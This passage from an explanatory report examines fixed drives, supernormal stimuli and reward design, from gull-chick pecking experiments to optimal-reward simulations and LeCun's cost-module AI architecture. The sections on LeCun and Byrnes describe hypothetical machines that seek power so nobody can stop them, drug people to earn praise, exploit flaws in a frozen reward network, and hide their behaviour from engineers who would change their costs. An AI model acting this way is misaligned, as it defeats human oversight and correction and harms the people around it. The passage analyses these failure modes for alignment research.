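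Avoidance also has to begin before the drive has had its effect. It can work for cigarettes and heroin, which people encounter late enough to have heard about them, but not for an inborn liking such as that for sweetness.

### Recognising the plaster egg

Deirdre Barrett, an evolutionary psychologist at Harvard Medical School, thinks that when a stimulus triggers a drive, the most important step in resisting it is recognising what is happening. In an essay for Rorotoko about her book on supernormal stimuli, she describes the biologist Niko Tinbergen's experiments, in which songbirds left their own eggs to sit on bright blue plaster ones so large that the birds kept sliding off and had to climb back on. Barrett writes that humans are the only animals that can notice they are sitting on a plaster egg "and climb off".

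Barrett holds that our large brains evolved to override instincts that lead us astray, and that willpower is a skill people can train. She also thinks people get pleasure from whatever they are used to, so a handful of tart berries can satisfy someone as much as a whole cake. If she is right, a better world model should make people harder to exploit.

But recognising a supernormal stimulus is not by itself a reason to refuse it. As with the sweet-eating agent, knowledge changes the choice only if the person also wants something else, such as to stay healthy. Barrett assumes this other desire when she advises people to trust intellect over instinct. She also offers the bird on its egg as a helpful image, but does not compare the self-control of people who know about supernormal stimuli with that of people who do not.

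She looks to regulation as well as willpower. The Harvard Gazette's *Playing on our instincts* reports that she wants government to limit supernormal stimuli where public health may be at risk, and her own essay suggests taxing or even banning junk food. A laboratory animal that escapes will return to natural stimuli, but people live among stimuli that other people designed, using the same intelligence that allows someone to recognise a fake such as the plaster egg.

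### Values that come from culture

If resisting a drive takes some other desire, that desire may come from language and culture. Millidge proposes in *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) that human values are mainly concepts the cortex absorbs from these sources, only loosely connected to innate drives. Once people have food, water and shelter, their drives give them little guidance, but they still have to decide what to do. According to Millidge, the brain then adopts ideas already in its world model as goals and uses its reward-learning machinery to pursue them.

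Millidge's proposal would explain why people often do not know what they want, hold contradictory values, and sometimes change them after a conversation or a move to a new culture. It would also help explain rapid moral change. Many societies accepted slavery for much of recorded history, and almost everyone now condemns it, though human drives can hardly have changed much. Millidge calls the proposal speculative and expects many of its details to be wrong.

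Rich countries have the most supernormal food, which people eat when they are not hungry. This is awkward for the view that drives subside when needs are met, because drives should then have the least influence in rich countries.

Byrnes objects that people absorb culture because innate drives make them want to. For instance, people copy the habits of those they admire much more than those of others. Every moral or political movement also draws on something people naturally find moving, such as compassion, indignation or spite, which is why nobody campaigns over whether trees have an odd or even number of leaves. A defender of Millidge could answer that the same drive for status leads to very different behaviour in a monastery and on a trading floor. These positions are compatible, since drives could determine which ideas catch on while culture supplies the ideas. Rigoli and Lennon (2025)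 say in *Cultural Incentive Learning* that research on values has neglected the psychological mechanisms by which culture shapes them, so it is hard to say how much drives and culture each contribute.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes two such drives. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy, and "Approval Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend thinks well of you. He expects a powerful agent with only Sympathy Reward to do something terrible, such as strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips. Approval Reward works against this because, in people, it develops into pride, honesty and respect for what others want.

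Byrnes is unsure whether those learned virtues would survive a large increase in power. He says that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures being caught and feeling ashamed. An agent clever enough never to be caught might stop feeling this restraint. But people can also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character. Nobody can bribe or brainwash a cartoon character into approving of them, so this kind of pride gives an agent no reason to seek control over its audience. Still, Byrnes worries that such pride may need occasional contact with real people who could catch the agent misbehaving. If it does, learned values would depend on an outside check that the agent's growing abilities could weaken.

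### LeCun's immutable cost

LeCun would rather not depend on the values an agent happens to pick up. His slides from a Harvard talk (LeCun, 2024) call for machines that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", that is, without relying on extra training to correct a system after it is built. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes the design.

The machine first estimates the present state of the world. A part called the *actor* proposes a series of actions, and the world model predicts the states that would follow. A *cost module* scores how uncomfortable each predicted state would be. The actor searches for the series of actions with the lowest total cost, and the machine carries it out.

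Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* also describes the two parts of the cost module. The *intrinsic cost* is hard-wired and measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the machine. It is therefore a fixed drive, with its sign reversed because the machine tries to minimize it. The *critic* is a learned value function that predicts future intrinsic cost.

The intrinsic cost of a state s could be a weighted sum of several basic drives:

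IC(s) = u₁ × IC₁(s) + u₂ × IC₂(s) + …

Another part, the *configurator*, can adjust the weights u₁, u₂ and so on for each task. Suppose a delivery robot has one hard-wired cost for battery use, with a weight of 1, and another for distress in people nearby, with a weight of 5. A short route through a crowd uses 2 units of battery and causes 1 unit of distress, so its total cost is 2 + 5 = 7. A longer, empty route uses 5 units of battery and has a total cost of 5, so the robot takes the longer route. A better world model helps the robot avoid distressing people because it can predict the distress before acting.

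If the configurator cut the weight on distress to 1 for an urgent delivery, the short route would cost 3 and the robot would push through the crowd, even though both drives would be unchanged. Fixed drives therefore guarantee little unless something also limits the configurator, and LeCun's paper does not settle how the configurator would learn to set the weights.

LeCun makes the intrinsic cost immutable to stop the machine's behaviour from collapsing or drifting in bad directions, but he explains this only briefly. A machine that could retrain its own costs might, for example, learn to score every state as perfectly comfortable, and would then have no reason to do anything. He has also argued that intelligence does not by itself create a wish to dominate. On this view a machine wants only what its designers build into it, so they can make it much more intelligent without making it want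 anything new.

The programme is now well funded. LeCun left Meta to build world models, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, and is executive chairman of a new company, AMI Labs. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts the company's funding at $1.03 billion. According to the same article, preprints from LeCun's circle in late May supported his approach to world models but showed that current models are still brittle. His approach trains a system to predict an abstract summary of what comes next and to ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact pixels of the next video frame.

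Much less is public about the drives. AMI Labs says in a statement that its agents will plan "subject to safety guardrails", without explaining what the guardrails are. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says the field still needs a few conceptual breakthroughs, and that people will remain the bosses of AI research assistants even when the assistants are better at research. In October, he had "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

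### What goes in the cost module?

Byrnes shares many of LeCun's assumptions about how such a machine would work, which makes his criticism more telling. Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that LeCun has not settled what to write in the cost module. LeCun's 2022 paper suggests hunger, pain and curiosity, along with social drives such as enjoying human company and finding human pain unpleasant. It mentions the social drives only briefly and does not explain how to program them.

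Hunger, pain and curiosity could each set a machine against the people around it. A robot that dislikes an empty battery has a reason to make sure nobody can stop it recharging. A robot that dislikes pain has a reason to gain power over anyone who might cause it. A curious robot may not want to wait for permission to explore. None of these robots needs a built-in wish to dominate, because control is useful for almost any purpose. That argument is a good answer to LeCun's point about intelligence and domination. Designers could leave out hunger and pain, but Byrnes thinks curiosity may be essential for the machine to learn at all.

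That leaves the social drives to restrain the others. LeCun does not say how to build them, so Byrnes tries to fill in the details. People would watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether a person nearby is joyful, is praising the robot or is in pain. Engineers would train a neural network to predict the ratings, then freeze it and install it in the cost module.

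Suppose the robot straps people to beds and gives them endless morphine and heroin, until they thank it deliriously for keeping the drip running. The frozen network might score this scene highly for company, joy and praise, and detect no pain. Byrnes thinks some failure of this general kind is likely, though he does not claim that the robot would certainly do this, since people can know that heroin is pleasurable without seeking it.

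Another of his examples reveals more about fixedness. The robot finds that films of happy people trigger its social drive, so it starts making its own. While editing, it discovers that certain strange textures make a film irresistible because they happen to fool the frozen network, which makes them a supernormal stimulus for the robot's drive. A network that kept learning from human ratings could correct this mistake, but LeCun's rule against changing the cost module forbids such learning. The critic could also misjudge unfamiliar plans, and a wide search would again favour the ones it overrates.

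LeCun's intrinsic cost is a frozen network, but its input is the machine's learned estimates of present and future states. It could therefore run into the problem Everitt and colleagues identified with changing representations, unless the designers also fix part of the machine's perception.

LeCun's general answer to worries of this kind is that engineers make things safe by repeated refinement, as they did with jet engines and cars. They could find the faults in an early cost module and write a better one. This is sensible for failures that are small and easy to see, but it works less well if the machine foresees that the engineers will change its costs and hides its behaviour from them. Refinement is also in tension with the design itself. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be protected from outside modification as well as from learning, so the engineers could improve the next machine but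 not the one already in use.

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* proposes changes to the architecture that might meet Byrnes's objections. Byrnes himself does not regard the problem as hopeless, because most people have innate drives that make them care about others. Some arrangement of drives must therefore be able to produce such care, though nobody has yet worked out how to write one as code.

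### Pain as a backstop

Gwern, who thinks many learners do aim at reward, has a more general reason for wanting a signal that learning cannot alter. He describes many systems as having two levels. A fast learner makes plans and predictions from limited evidence, and can become badly mistaken. A slow, crude process evaluates the learner by its results. For example, a company's planners can persuade themselves of almost anything, but the company still goes bankrupt if it runs out of money.

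Pain helps protect the body because it persists even when a person has reasons to ignore it. A climber may have an excellent argument for continuing on an injured ankle, but the ankle will still hurt. If pain were only information, like a warning light, the climber could weigh it against the view from the summit and carry on. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves severely, even though they can learn which things are dangerous.

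Gwern describes the surgeon Paul Brand's attempt to make an artificial pain system for patients who had lost feeling in their hands through leprosy. Patients tended to ignore warning signals that did not hurt. When Brand's team used electric shocks instead, patients could switch the device off before doing something that would trigger a shock. They understood both the danger and the device, and used that understanding to get around the protection. This is good support for Gwern's claim that a backstop must be out of the learner's control, though these patients had grown used to living without pain and may have resented a machine that brought it back.

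A backstop can correct only the errors that it detects. Pain stops a child from touching a stove twice, but a dog that drinks antifreeze feels no pain until after it has drunk it, and sugar may lead to heart disease only decades later. Gwern can reply that the signal does not have to catch everything, as long as it depends on something real that the learner cannot argue away. That is a fair defence of pain but a weaker one of sweetness, because a fixed signal that makes an agent stop often does little harm when it is wrong, while one that makes it want more can lead it a long way in the wrong direction.

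Even innate reactions do not always provide an independent check on what someone has learned. Byrnes thinks that a learned prediction alone can trigger some of them. If the thought of a spider is enough to make someone's heart race, then meeting a harmless garden spider also makes it race, so the fear seems justified every time, even though the person's own mistaken prediction caused the reaction. Such a fear can last through thousands of harmless encounters unless the person has carefully designed therapy.

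### Whether the drive should lose its grip

A hunger striker shows how these hopes conflict. Hunger is about as fixed as a drive can be, yet the striker overrides it for a political belief learned from other people. Turner and Pope can cite this as a case of learned values overriding a drive. On Gwern's view, it looks like a failed backstop, because the striker may die for a mistaken belief. The strike is probably disastrous for the striker's reproductive fitness, though it may succeed by the striker's own standard.

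One could try to combine the two by letting learned values overrule attractions such as sugar but not alarms such as pain. People do this to some extent. However, an agent with enough foresight to avoid its first cigarette also has enough to take a painkiller before a race. If it can decide which drives to obey, all of them are within its control.

Byrnes describes the same conflict in his recent notes. If an agent keeps adjusting its desires to fit a fixed signal, new technology will eventually put it in situations where the signal no longer means what the designers intended. If it stops adjusting, its concepts will still change as it learns, and a desire for something good may become a desire for something else. Byrnes finds both outcomes unacceptable, and says he has often rejected one plan because of the first problem and then its replacement because of the second.

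He now leans mostly towards continued adjustment, which is how people already live, and hopes the agent will use its foresight to preserve the values that matter to it. He has also become less hopeful about what an agent gains when its desires stop following the drive. He now thinks this change by itself tends to produce phobias and excessive caution, and that kindness depends on having a drive that responds to the right thing to begin with.

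## Why the best drive depends on what its owner can learn

A drive that responds to the right thing in a simple animal may respond to the wrong thing in one that understands more. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins explained that genes build a brain but act far too slowly to control it from moment to moment, and they cannot encode in advance the details of the world it will live in. Instead, they determine which sensations are rewarding, and the animal learns the rest. Dawkins's list of rewards includes a sweet taste, orgasm and a smiling child, while pain, nausea and a screaming child are things to avoid. This arrangement takes far fewer inborn rules than a full set of instructions would, and it can work in surroundings that no ancestor met.

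A built-in list of rewards still depends on the forecast that sweet tastes and orgasms will go on helping genes to survive. Dawkins's examples of failure are saccharin, masturbation and overeating sugar where it is unnaturally plentiful. He also imagined that the trend towards cleverer brains might end with genes giving the animal a single instruction, "do whatever you think best to keep us alive", though he added that no species has got that far. The instruction would suit an animal that could predict the effects of everything it did, but a mouse that followed it would probably die. Economists have since worked out what kind of list would suit animals whose foresight falls between the two.

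### Pleasure as a correction for ignorance

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why people enjoy food and sex for their own sake, when natural selection favours whatever leaves the most successful descendants. In their model, an agent can accept or reject an option, such as food that a jealous rival is guarding. It survives to reproduce with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. It sees imperfect signs of both probabilities and forms an estimate, δ, of the difference between them. Success is worth 1 to the agent, and accepting brings an extra y, which is the pleasure of eating. It therefore accepts when

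δ + y > 0.

Over many generations, selection adjusts y to the value that makes success most likely. If Δ is the true difference, p − q, the best y satisfies

E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0.

When the agent is exactly undecided, the two choices should be equally good on average. If the agent reads the signs correctly, an estimate of zero means the true difference is zero on average, so the best y is 0. An agent that fully understood the consequences of eating would do best to get no pleasure from it and to eat only to survive and reproduce, because pleasure is useful only for correcting mistakes.

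Selection could correct the agent's beliefs instead, but this is much harder. If some animals like carrots slightly more than others do, selection can favour whichever taste works best without any animal knowing why. Building in knowledge of vitamin A and all its effects on the body would take a far larger search. Samuelson and Swinkels reckon that a summary of nutritional knowledge would run to thousands of pages and still guide people less well than their tastes do. For the same reason, pleasure should cover only what the agent fails to understand. If the agent likes sex and knows what leads to it, courtship needs no separate reward.

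One of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples lets us work out what happens when the agent learns more. Suppose p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent always knows it. The value of q is always one third, but the agent doesn't know this, and its guess is also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. They show that the best y is then one third. They don't consider an agent that discovers q, but the success rates are easy to calculate.

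| What the agent knows about q | No pleasure in accepting (y = 0) | Pleasure of one third (y = 1/3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| That it is one third | 55.6% | 50.0% |

The pleasure helps the ignorant agent, which rejects options too readily. But the informed agent accepts everything, since even an option that is almost certain to kill it scores slightly higher than rejecting. Its success rate falls from 52.5% to 50%, and because the food, the dangers and the drive are unchanged, the fall is due to the agent's learning. If the agent knows q on only some occasions, having this pleasure is better than having none until the share of those occasions passes 4 in 13, or about 31%.

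Learning also makes this agent easier to exploit. If an enemy offers it an option with almost no chance of survival, the ignorant agent accepts about a third of the time, when its guess about q happens to be very low, while the informed agent always accepts. This is a worse result for growing agents than the candy-bar argument suggests, because the exploitation requires no new food or technology. It does require that selection has no time to readjust the drive.

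Selection can reduce the problem by making the drive depend on the situation. Samuelson and Swinkels compare a steak on the table with one that must be hunted. People can judge fairly well whether a particular hunt is too dangerous. They are worse at judging whether food is plentiful enough to skip a meal safely, since a famine could still come next year. Selection might therefore combine a moderate pleasure in eating steak with some displeasure at leaving a visible steak uneaten. People's beliefs would then have more influence on whether they hunt than on whether they eat a steak in front of them.

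Sellers can also exploit this arrangement. Samuelson and Swinkels mention shops that spread the smell of fresh biscuits through a shopping centre. Customers may know why the smell is there and still feel worse for walking past. Knowledge helps more when people use it earlier, for instance by putting the cashews away before dinner, because the displeasure depends on seeing the food.

### When the individual knows things its ancestors did not

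In the example above, the agent discovered the fact that its drive had stood in for. An animal also learns facts that selection could not have built into its drives, such as where the food is today. In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) ask how a drive should combine these two kinds of information.

Suppose the best amount to eat is σ, and the cost of a mistake is the square of the error. Ancestral experience suggests an amount s, with error variance vₛ. The individual's own observations suggest t, with error variance vₜ. The best choice is an average that gives more weight to the more precise source:

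x* = λs + (1 − λ)t, where λ = (1/vₛ) / (1/vₛ + 1/vₜ).

The individual does not know s, but selection can still lead it to choose x* by giving it a drive to stay near s:

utility = fitness − [λ / (1 − λ)] × (x − s)².

If both variances are 1, then λ is one half and the drive has a weight of 1. The individual settles halfway between s and t, with an average squared error of 0.5. If its own observations become nine times as precise, the drive's weight should fall to one ninth, which would reduce the error to 0.1. With the old weight, the individual still settles halfway, and its error is 0.28. Learning helps in this case, since the error was 0.5 before, but the outdated drive keeps it nearly three times as high as it could be.

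Suppose instead that the individual learns s from a nutrition textbook, but its own observations get no better. It combines s and t correctly and concludes that the point halfway between them is best. Its drive then pulls it halfway from that point towards s, so the ancestral evidence counts twice and the error rises to 0.625. In both models, the agent does worse when it learns what its drive already reflects and better when it learns something new, though it would gain more with a better drive.

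Rayo and Robson accept that modern conditions, especially contraception, may have made this whole mechanism a poor guide to fitness. If the ancestral amount is now wrong by 10 units, an individual with equal weights will be wrong by 5, even if it knows the right amount exactly. But the error does not keep growing, because the pull is towards a fixed amount.

The model also implies that a drive's strength should depend on more than the importance of what it concerns. Rayo and Robson give the example of a hiker on Baffin Island who worries more about polar bears than about rivers, although the rivers are the greater danger overall because there are so many to cross. The hiker often has good reason to cross a river but rarely to approach a bear, so selection could leave rivers to the hiker's own judgement. Samuelson and Swinkels similarly expect strong inborn fears of dangers that people cannot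 safely investigate. Such fears should stay useful for longer as the world model grows, at least while people learn about bears mainly by meeting them.

### Searching for the best reward by computer

Computer scientists can imitate selection by testing many drives on a simulated learner. David Ackley and Michael Littman did this in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1991), with a population of creatures that looked for plants and tried to avoid carnivores. Each creature inherited two neural networks. One rated the creature's situation and stayed fixed for life. The other chose its actions and learned from whether that rating rose or fell. Populations that could both evolve and learn tended to last longer than those that could do only one.

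In one very long run, selection at first preserved the genes that made creatures judge it good to be near plants. Later it preserved the genes that made them approach plants from birth, and the judgement became free to drift. The judgement had mattered mainly because it taught the creatures to approach plants, which they now did by instinct.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, classify what Ackley and Littman evolved as secondary reward, which is closer to a value function than to a basic drive. It still counts as a fixed drive in this report. Singh and his colleagues wanted a general theory of the basic drives, and they define an *optimal reward* as the one that gives a particular learner the greatest expected fitness across a range of environments. Because the optimal reward depends on the learner, two animals in the same environments may need different drives.

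In Singh and colleagues' first experiment, a simulated animal lived on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose only when it ate, but it couldn't eat while thirsty. They tested 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Many of these produced more fitness than any that rewarded only eating, and all of those that did so penalized thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a great deal. The best results came with a penalty of 0.04, on a scale where rewards ran from −1 to 1, while some rewards made drinking so attractive that the animal rarely ate.

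Another experiment put the food in boxes that the animal had to open. For the first 10,000 steps of its life the boxes were empty, so opening them did nothing for its fitness. The best reward the team found still favoured opening boxes. An animal with this reward played with them in its youth and was ready to eat as soon as food appeared, whereas an animal rewarded only for eating had to start learning then.

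Both animals learned by simple trial and error, without a world model. An animal that could already predict that drinking would let it eat, or that boxes would one day contain food, would need the extra rewards less. The 2024 simulation *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* makes the search for reward functions more lifelike. Its agents inherit a reward function from a parent and die according to their age and energy, so reward functions can spread by helping a population grow, without a central program selecting them.

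### A bird that plans ahead

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) provides the most direct evidence, from experiments that varied how far ahead the learner could plan. A simulated bird lived among three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. Whenever it ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The bird learned a model of this world and used it to look a fixed number of steps ahead. Eight steps were always enough to see a worm.

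The designers wanted the bird to eat as many worms as possible. At each planning depth from 0 to 9, they searched for the best mixture of a reward for eating and a reward for novelty, which the bird got for actions it had not recently taken in the same place. With no planning, the bird moved at random whatever its reward. With eight or more steps of planning, no mixture did better than a reward for eating alone. At depths in between, the novelty reward helped a lot, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning. When a bird that plans only a few steps ahead is far from a worm, the reward for eating gives it no basis for choosing between actions, and the novelty reward makes it search systematically.

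Planning further ahead is only one part of modelling capacity. In the next experiment the bird could plan without limit, but it couldn't see a worm until it reached one, and it couldn't remember which corridors it had already checked.

| Bird | Worms eaten per 100,000 steps |
| --- | --- |
| Unlimited planning, reward for eating only | About 1 |
| Random movement | 600 |
| Unlimited planning, best mixture of rewards | 7,450 |
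| Planning with memory of the corridors checked | 11,530 |

The first bird got stuck and did far worse than chance because its model predicted food where it had found food before. More planning does not compensate for a poor model. The best mixture gave novelty almost seven times as much weight as eating.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that such extra rewards help less as agents become less limited, and the first experiment supports this. But they searched for a new reward at every planning depth, and did not report how a far-sighted bird performs with a reward that suited a short-sighted one. Their results therefore show that extra rewards become unnecessary, but not whether they become harmful.

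Under the mixture with the heavy weight on novelty, an action the bird last took 50 steps ago earns 0.18 more than one it took 5 steps ago, while eating a worm earns an extra 0.15. A bird with a good memory and long foresight could be harmed because it could often choose novelty over food.

Some extra rewards fade by themselves. In a third experiment, the corridors had a dark room in the middle where the bird could not tell two locations apart. When rewarded only for eating, it kept going in and out of the room and ate about 1,380 worms per 100,000 steps. Sorg and colleagues then added a penalty for situations in which its predictions kept failing, and a bonus for actions it had rarely tried. The bird learned to take the long way round and ate about 8,950. The penalty averages out to almost nothing where the model is accurate, and the bonus shrinks every time the bird repeats an action, so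 a better learner would receive less of both. But a bird that the penalty keeps out of the dark room may never discover that its improved model now works there.

### Extra rewards that a strong planner can ignore

*The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) discusses a chess program that is rewarded for capturing the opponent's queen as well as for winning. The extra reward may help a program that can look only a few moves ahead, because the capture comes much sooner than the end of the game. A stronger program can find ways to collect it at the expense of winning. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a capture 0.5. A plan that wins for certain without taking the queen scores 1. A plan that takes the queen but wins only 60% of the time scores 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 on average. The program chooses the second plan and gives up 40% of its wins.

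In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one kind of extra reward never causes this problem. The designer first gives every state s a score, Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to a new state s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 by which the agent reduces the value of a reward for each step it has to wait. The extra rewards along any plan then add up to

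[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Every potential except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and only the first remains. This requires the potentials to be bounded, so that the last term shrinks to zero. The agent cannot change where it started, so every plan gains or loses the same amount and the best plan does not change.

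In the chess example, let the potential be 0.5 while the game is in progress and the opponent has no queen, and 0 otherwise. The game is certain to end, so no discount is needed. Capturing the queen still earns 0.5 straight away, which encourages a short-sighted program, but the program loses that 0.5 when the game ends. The two plans now score 1 and 0.6, so a strong program chooses the certain win.

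Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any extra reward without this form changes the best policy for some environment and original reward. They describe a simulated cyclist that other researchers had rewarded for progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in circles, because it received no penalty for riding away from the goal. An extra reward based on potential would have penalised the half of each circle that led away from the goal.

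If an agent looks only d steps ahead, the same sum gives the potential of the last state it considers a weight of γ to the power d. If γ is 0.9, the weight is 0.9 at one step, 0.43 at eight and about 0.005 at fifty. The extra reward therefore guides a weak planner but hardly affects a strong one, and the designer never has to adjust it.

However, Sorg found that some limited agents do better with other rewards than with even the best rewards of this safe form. The designer chooses the safe rewards to suit the environment and the task, generally without considering the agent's particular weaknesses. The forgetful bird, for instance, needed a reason to keep searching all its life. A designer may therefore have to choose between the drive that helps an agent most today and one that will still be safe when the agent improves. Ng, Harada and Russell's guarantee also applies only to the extra reward.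 If the original reward is a poor match for the designer's goal, the policy that is best under that reward will still fail to match the goal.

Designers can also reward a means to an end without intending to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an assistant that tries to infer the goals of a user named Alice from what she does. Alice eats vegetables for her health and may dislike the taste, but common methods of learning goals from behaviour cannot distinguish eating vegetables for health from eating them for pleasure. The mistake does little harm while the assistant knows of no other healthy food. If it later learns to make something equally healthy that Alice likes better, it will still have a reason to serve her vegetables.

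### Which drives should get worse

These results suggest that a drive is most likely to go bad when it gives a constant bonus for a means to an end and its owner later learns what the means achieves. The pleasure of accepting in Samuelson and Swinkels's example is such a drive, and so is the program's reward for taking queens. If the owner can also collect the bonus repeatedly, as the cyclist did, better planning may lead it to abandon the original goal. The taste for sweetness fits this description fairly well, since each sweet mouthful brings a reward that nothing later takes away, though satiety provides a partial limit.

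As an animal learns more, hunger should cause fewer problems than a taste for sweetness. In the homeostatic theory of reward, removing a bodily deficit is rewarding and letting it return is equally unpleasant. An animal therefore gains nothing by going from full to hungry and back again, much as with potential-based rewards. Curiosity that depends on how much the agent still has to learn should also cause less trouble than a permanent liking for novelty, because it fades as the agent's world model improves.

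Fears of things that are dangerous to investigate should also remain useful. When such a fear is wrong, its owner usually misses an opportunity, and that loss can still be large. The informed agent would lose just as much from an equally strong dislike of accepting options, since it would then turn down many that were good for it.

All these predictions assume that the agent also cares about something closer to the intended standard, such as surviving, eating worms or winning at chess. The extra drive becomes redundant because the agent learns to pursue that goal without it. No animal is known to have an inborn drive for reproductive fitness itself, and few programmers can write down everything they want. An agent that cares only about the means to the intended standard would gain nothing by losing its drives, however much it learned, because if it stopped enjoying food, for example, it would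 have no other reason to eat.

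## How animals respond to stimuli beyond the natural range

The worked example assumed that the agent's drive would score a sweetness of 30 at 30. The sweetest fruit only reached 8, so natural selection never acted on the drive's response to 30, which could just as well have been 8 or 0. If drives usually weaken outside the range that formed them, an agent that learns to make strange new things will mostly be indifferent to them, but if drives keep rising, the agent will want those things more than anything in nature. Since the 1930s, biologists have investigated how drives respond outside that range by giving animals eggs, bills and mates unlike any their ancestors met.

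### Gull chicks and the striped rod

A newly hatched herring gull begs for food by pecking at its parent's bill, which is yellow with a red patch near the tip. The biologist Niko Tinbergen thought that inborn responses like this one depend on only a few features of an object, which he called "sign stimuli". In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (1948), he also argued that the effects of these features add together. Male grayling butterflies, for example, chase passing females, and they chased paper models more often if the models were dark, fluttered and came close. A white model that glided smoothly attracted few males, but painting it dark or making it flutter increased their response by about the same amount.

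If features add up like this, a stimulus can be strong without looking much like the real thing. In tests published in 1950, Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck showed herring gull chicks a series of model heads, each slightly altered. The chicks pecked most at a long, thin red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip, rather than at any of the heads.

Later doubts about the gull work concerned the red patch, not the rod. Carel ten Cate, a biologist at Leiden University, compared the original data on the patch with Tinbergen's publications and found that the published accounts departed further from the data over the years. In the original data, chicks pecked more at a model with a black patch than at one with a red patch. Tinbergen attributed this to having shown the red-patched model more often than the others, and he later adjusted the figures.

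In *Tinbergen revisited* (2009), ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues repeated Tinbergen's experiment in two ways, using replicas of the original models. When they showed the red patch more often than the others, the chicks lost interest in it disproportionately, so it was not their favourite. When they showed every model equally often, the chicks preferred red. Tinbergen's adjustment was therefore about right, but he had never carried out the experiment he later described.

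In *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, Ross-Smith (2009) points out that Tinbergen and Perdeck never assessed the rod's effect statistically. She tested the rod on lesser black-backed gulls, close relatives of the herring gull, on an island in the Bristol Channel. She hatched eggs in an incubator, so that the chicks had never seen a parent, and counted their pecks at each model over 30 seconds. In one experiment, 22 chicks saw a plain model head, the rod, and four heads that each had one feature of the rod. In another, 22 chicks saw heads with three of the rod's four features.

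| Model | Pecks when the head had only this feature | Pecks when the head had the other three features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White stripes | 17.1 | 14.1 |
| Red bill | 13.9 | 17.6 |
| Extra length | 11.1 | 18.9 |
| Thinness | 10.5 | 22.3 |
| *Plain head, for comparison* | 10.4 | 20.1 |
| *Rod, for comparison* | 20.9 | 22.0 |

In the first experiment the rod drew twice as many pecks as the plain head, a difference of 10.5. The separate effects of the four features added up to 10.95 pecks. Such a close match must be partly luck, because each comparison between two models has a standard error of 1.44 pecks, which implies an error of nearly 4 in the gap between the summed effects and the rod's effect. The features could have fallen several pecks short of adding up without the experiment detecting it.

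In the second experiment, removing the stripes reduced pecking more than removing anything else, which confirms that they matter most. But this time the plain head did almost as well as the rod, and the difference was not statistically significant. Ross-Smith suggests that seeing so many exciting models made the chicks more ready to peck at everything. In a third experiment, with 31 chicks, the rod drew 21.7 pecks and the plain head 17.1. The effect is real but weaker than its fame suggests, because the rod's advantage ranged from about double the pecks to no reliable difference, depending on what else the chicks saw.

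The stripes are the strongest feature, which is also odd because no large gull has white stripes on its bill. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the rod resembled the bill seen from below, where the red patch would look like a long, thin mark to a crouching chick. Ross-Smith tested this with a model of the bill's underside, which drew 16.2 pecks, no more than the side view. The explanation also doesn't account for why chicks of gull species without a red patch respond to such rods.

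Ross-Smith thinks the rod may look like food. Gulls often bring worms and small fish to very young chicks, and ragworms are thin, reddish and ringed. She cites an earlier study in which chicks called to models that looked like heads but pecked at rods in near silence, as though they took them for something to eat. She cannot rule out that the rod just happens to excite a chick's nervous system. If she is right about food, the rod would be triggering a response that evolved for food rather than acting as an exaggerated version of the parent's bill.

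Related birds do not all share the preference for extreme shapes. Hailman tested a very long, thin bill on another species in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*, and it was not among the models that chicks pecked significantly more. Chicks can also prefer their species' winter bill to its breeding-season bill. In *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura*, Quine and Cullen (1964) found that chicks pecked more at a red bill with a black tip, which adults have in winter, than at the plain red bill that adults have in the breeding season.

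Peck counts measure a drive only indirectly, because a drive scores outcomes, whereas a sign stimulus triggers an action. A chick that pecks at something twice as fast doesn't necessarily value it twice as much. The experiments also don't compare animals that predict the world better or worse. Ross-Smith's incubator chicks were at most about two days old. The rod's advantage over the head grew with age during that time, but she attributes the general rise in pecking to better coordination and perhaps hunger. The chicks didn't find or make the rod themselves, so the experiments test how an animal responds to a strange stimulus, not whether learning would lead it to one.

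### Eggs and butterflies

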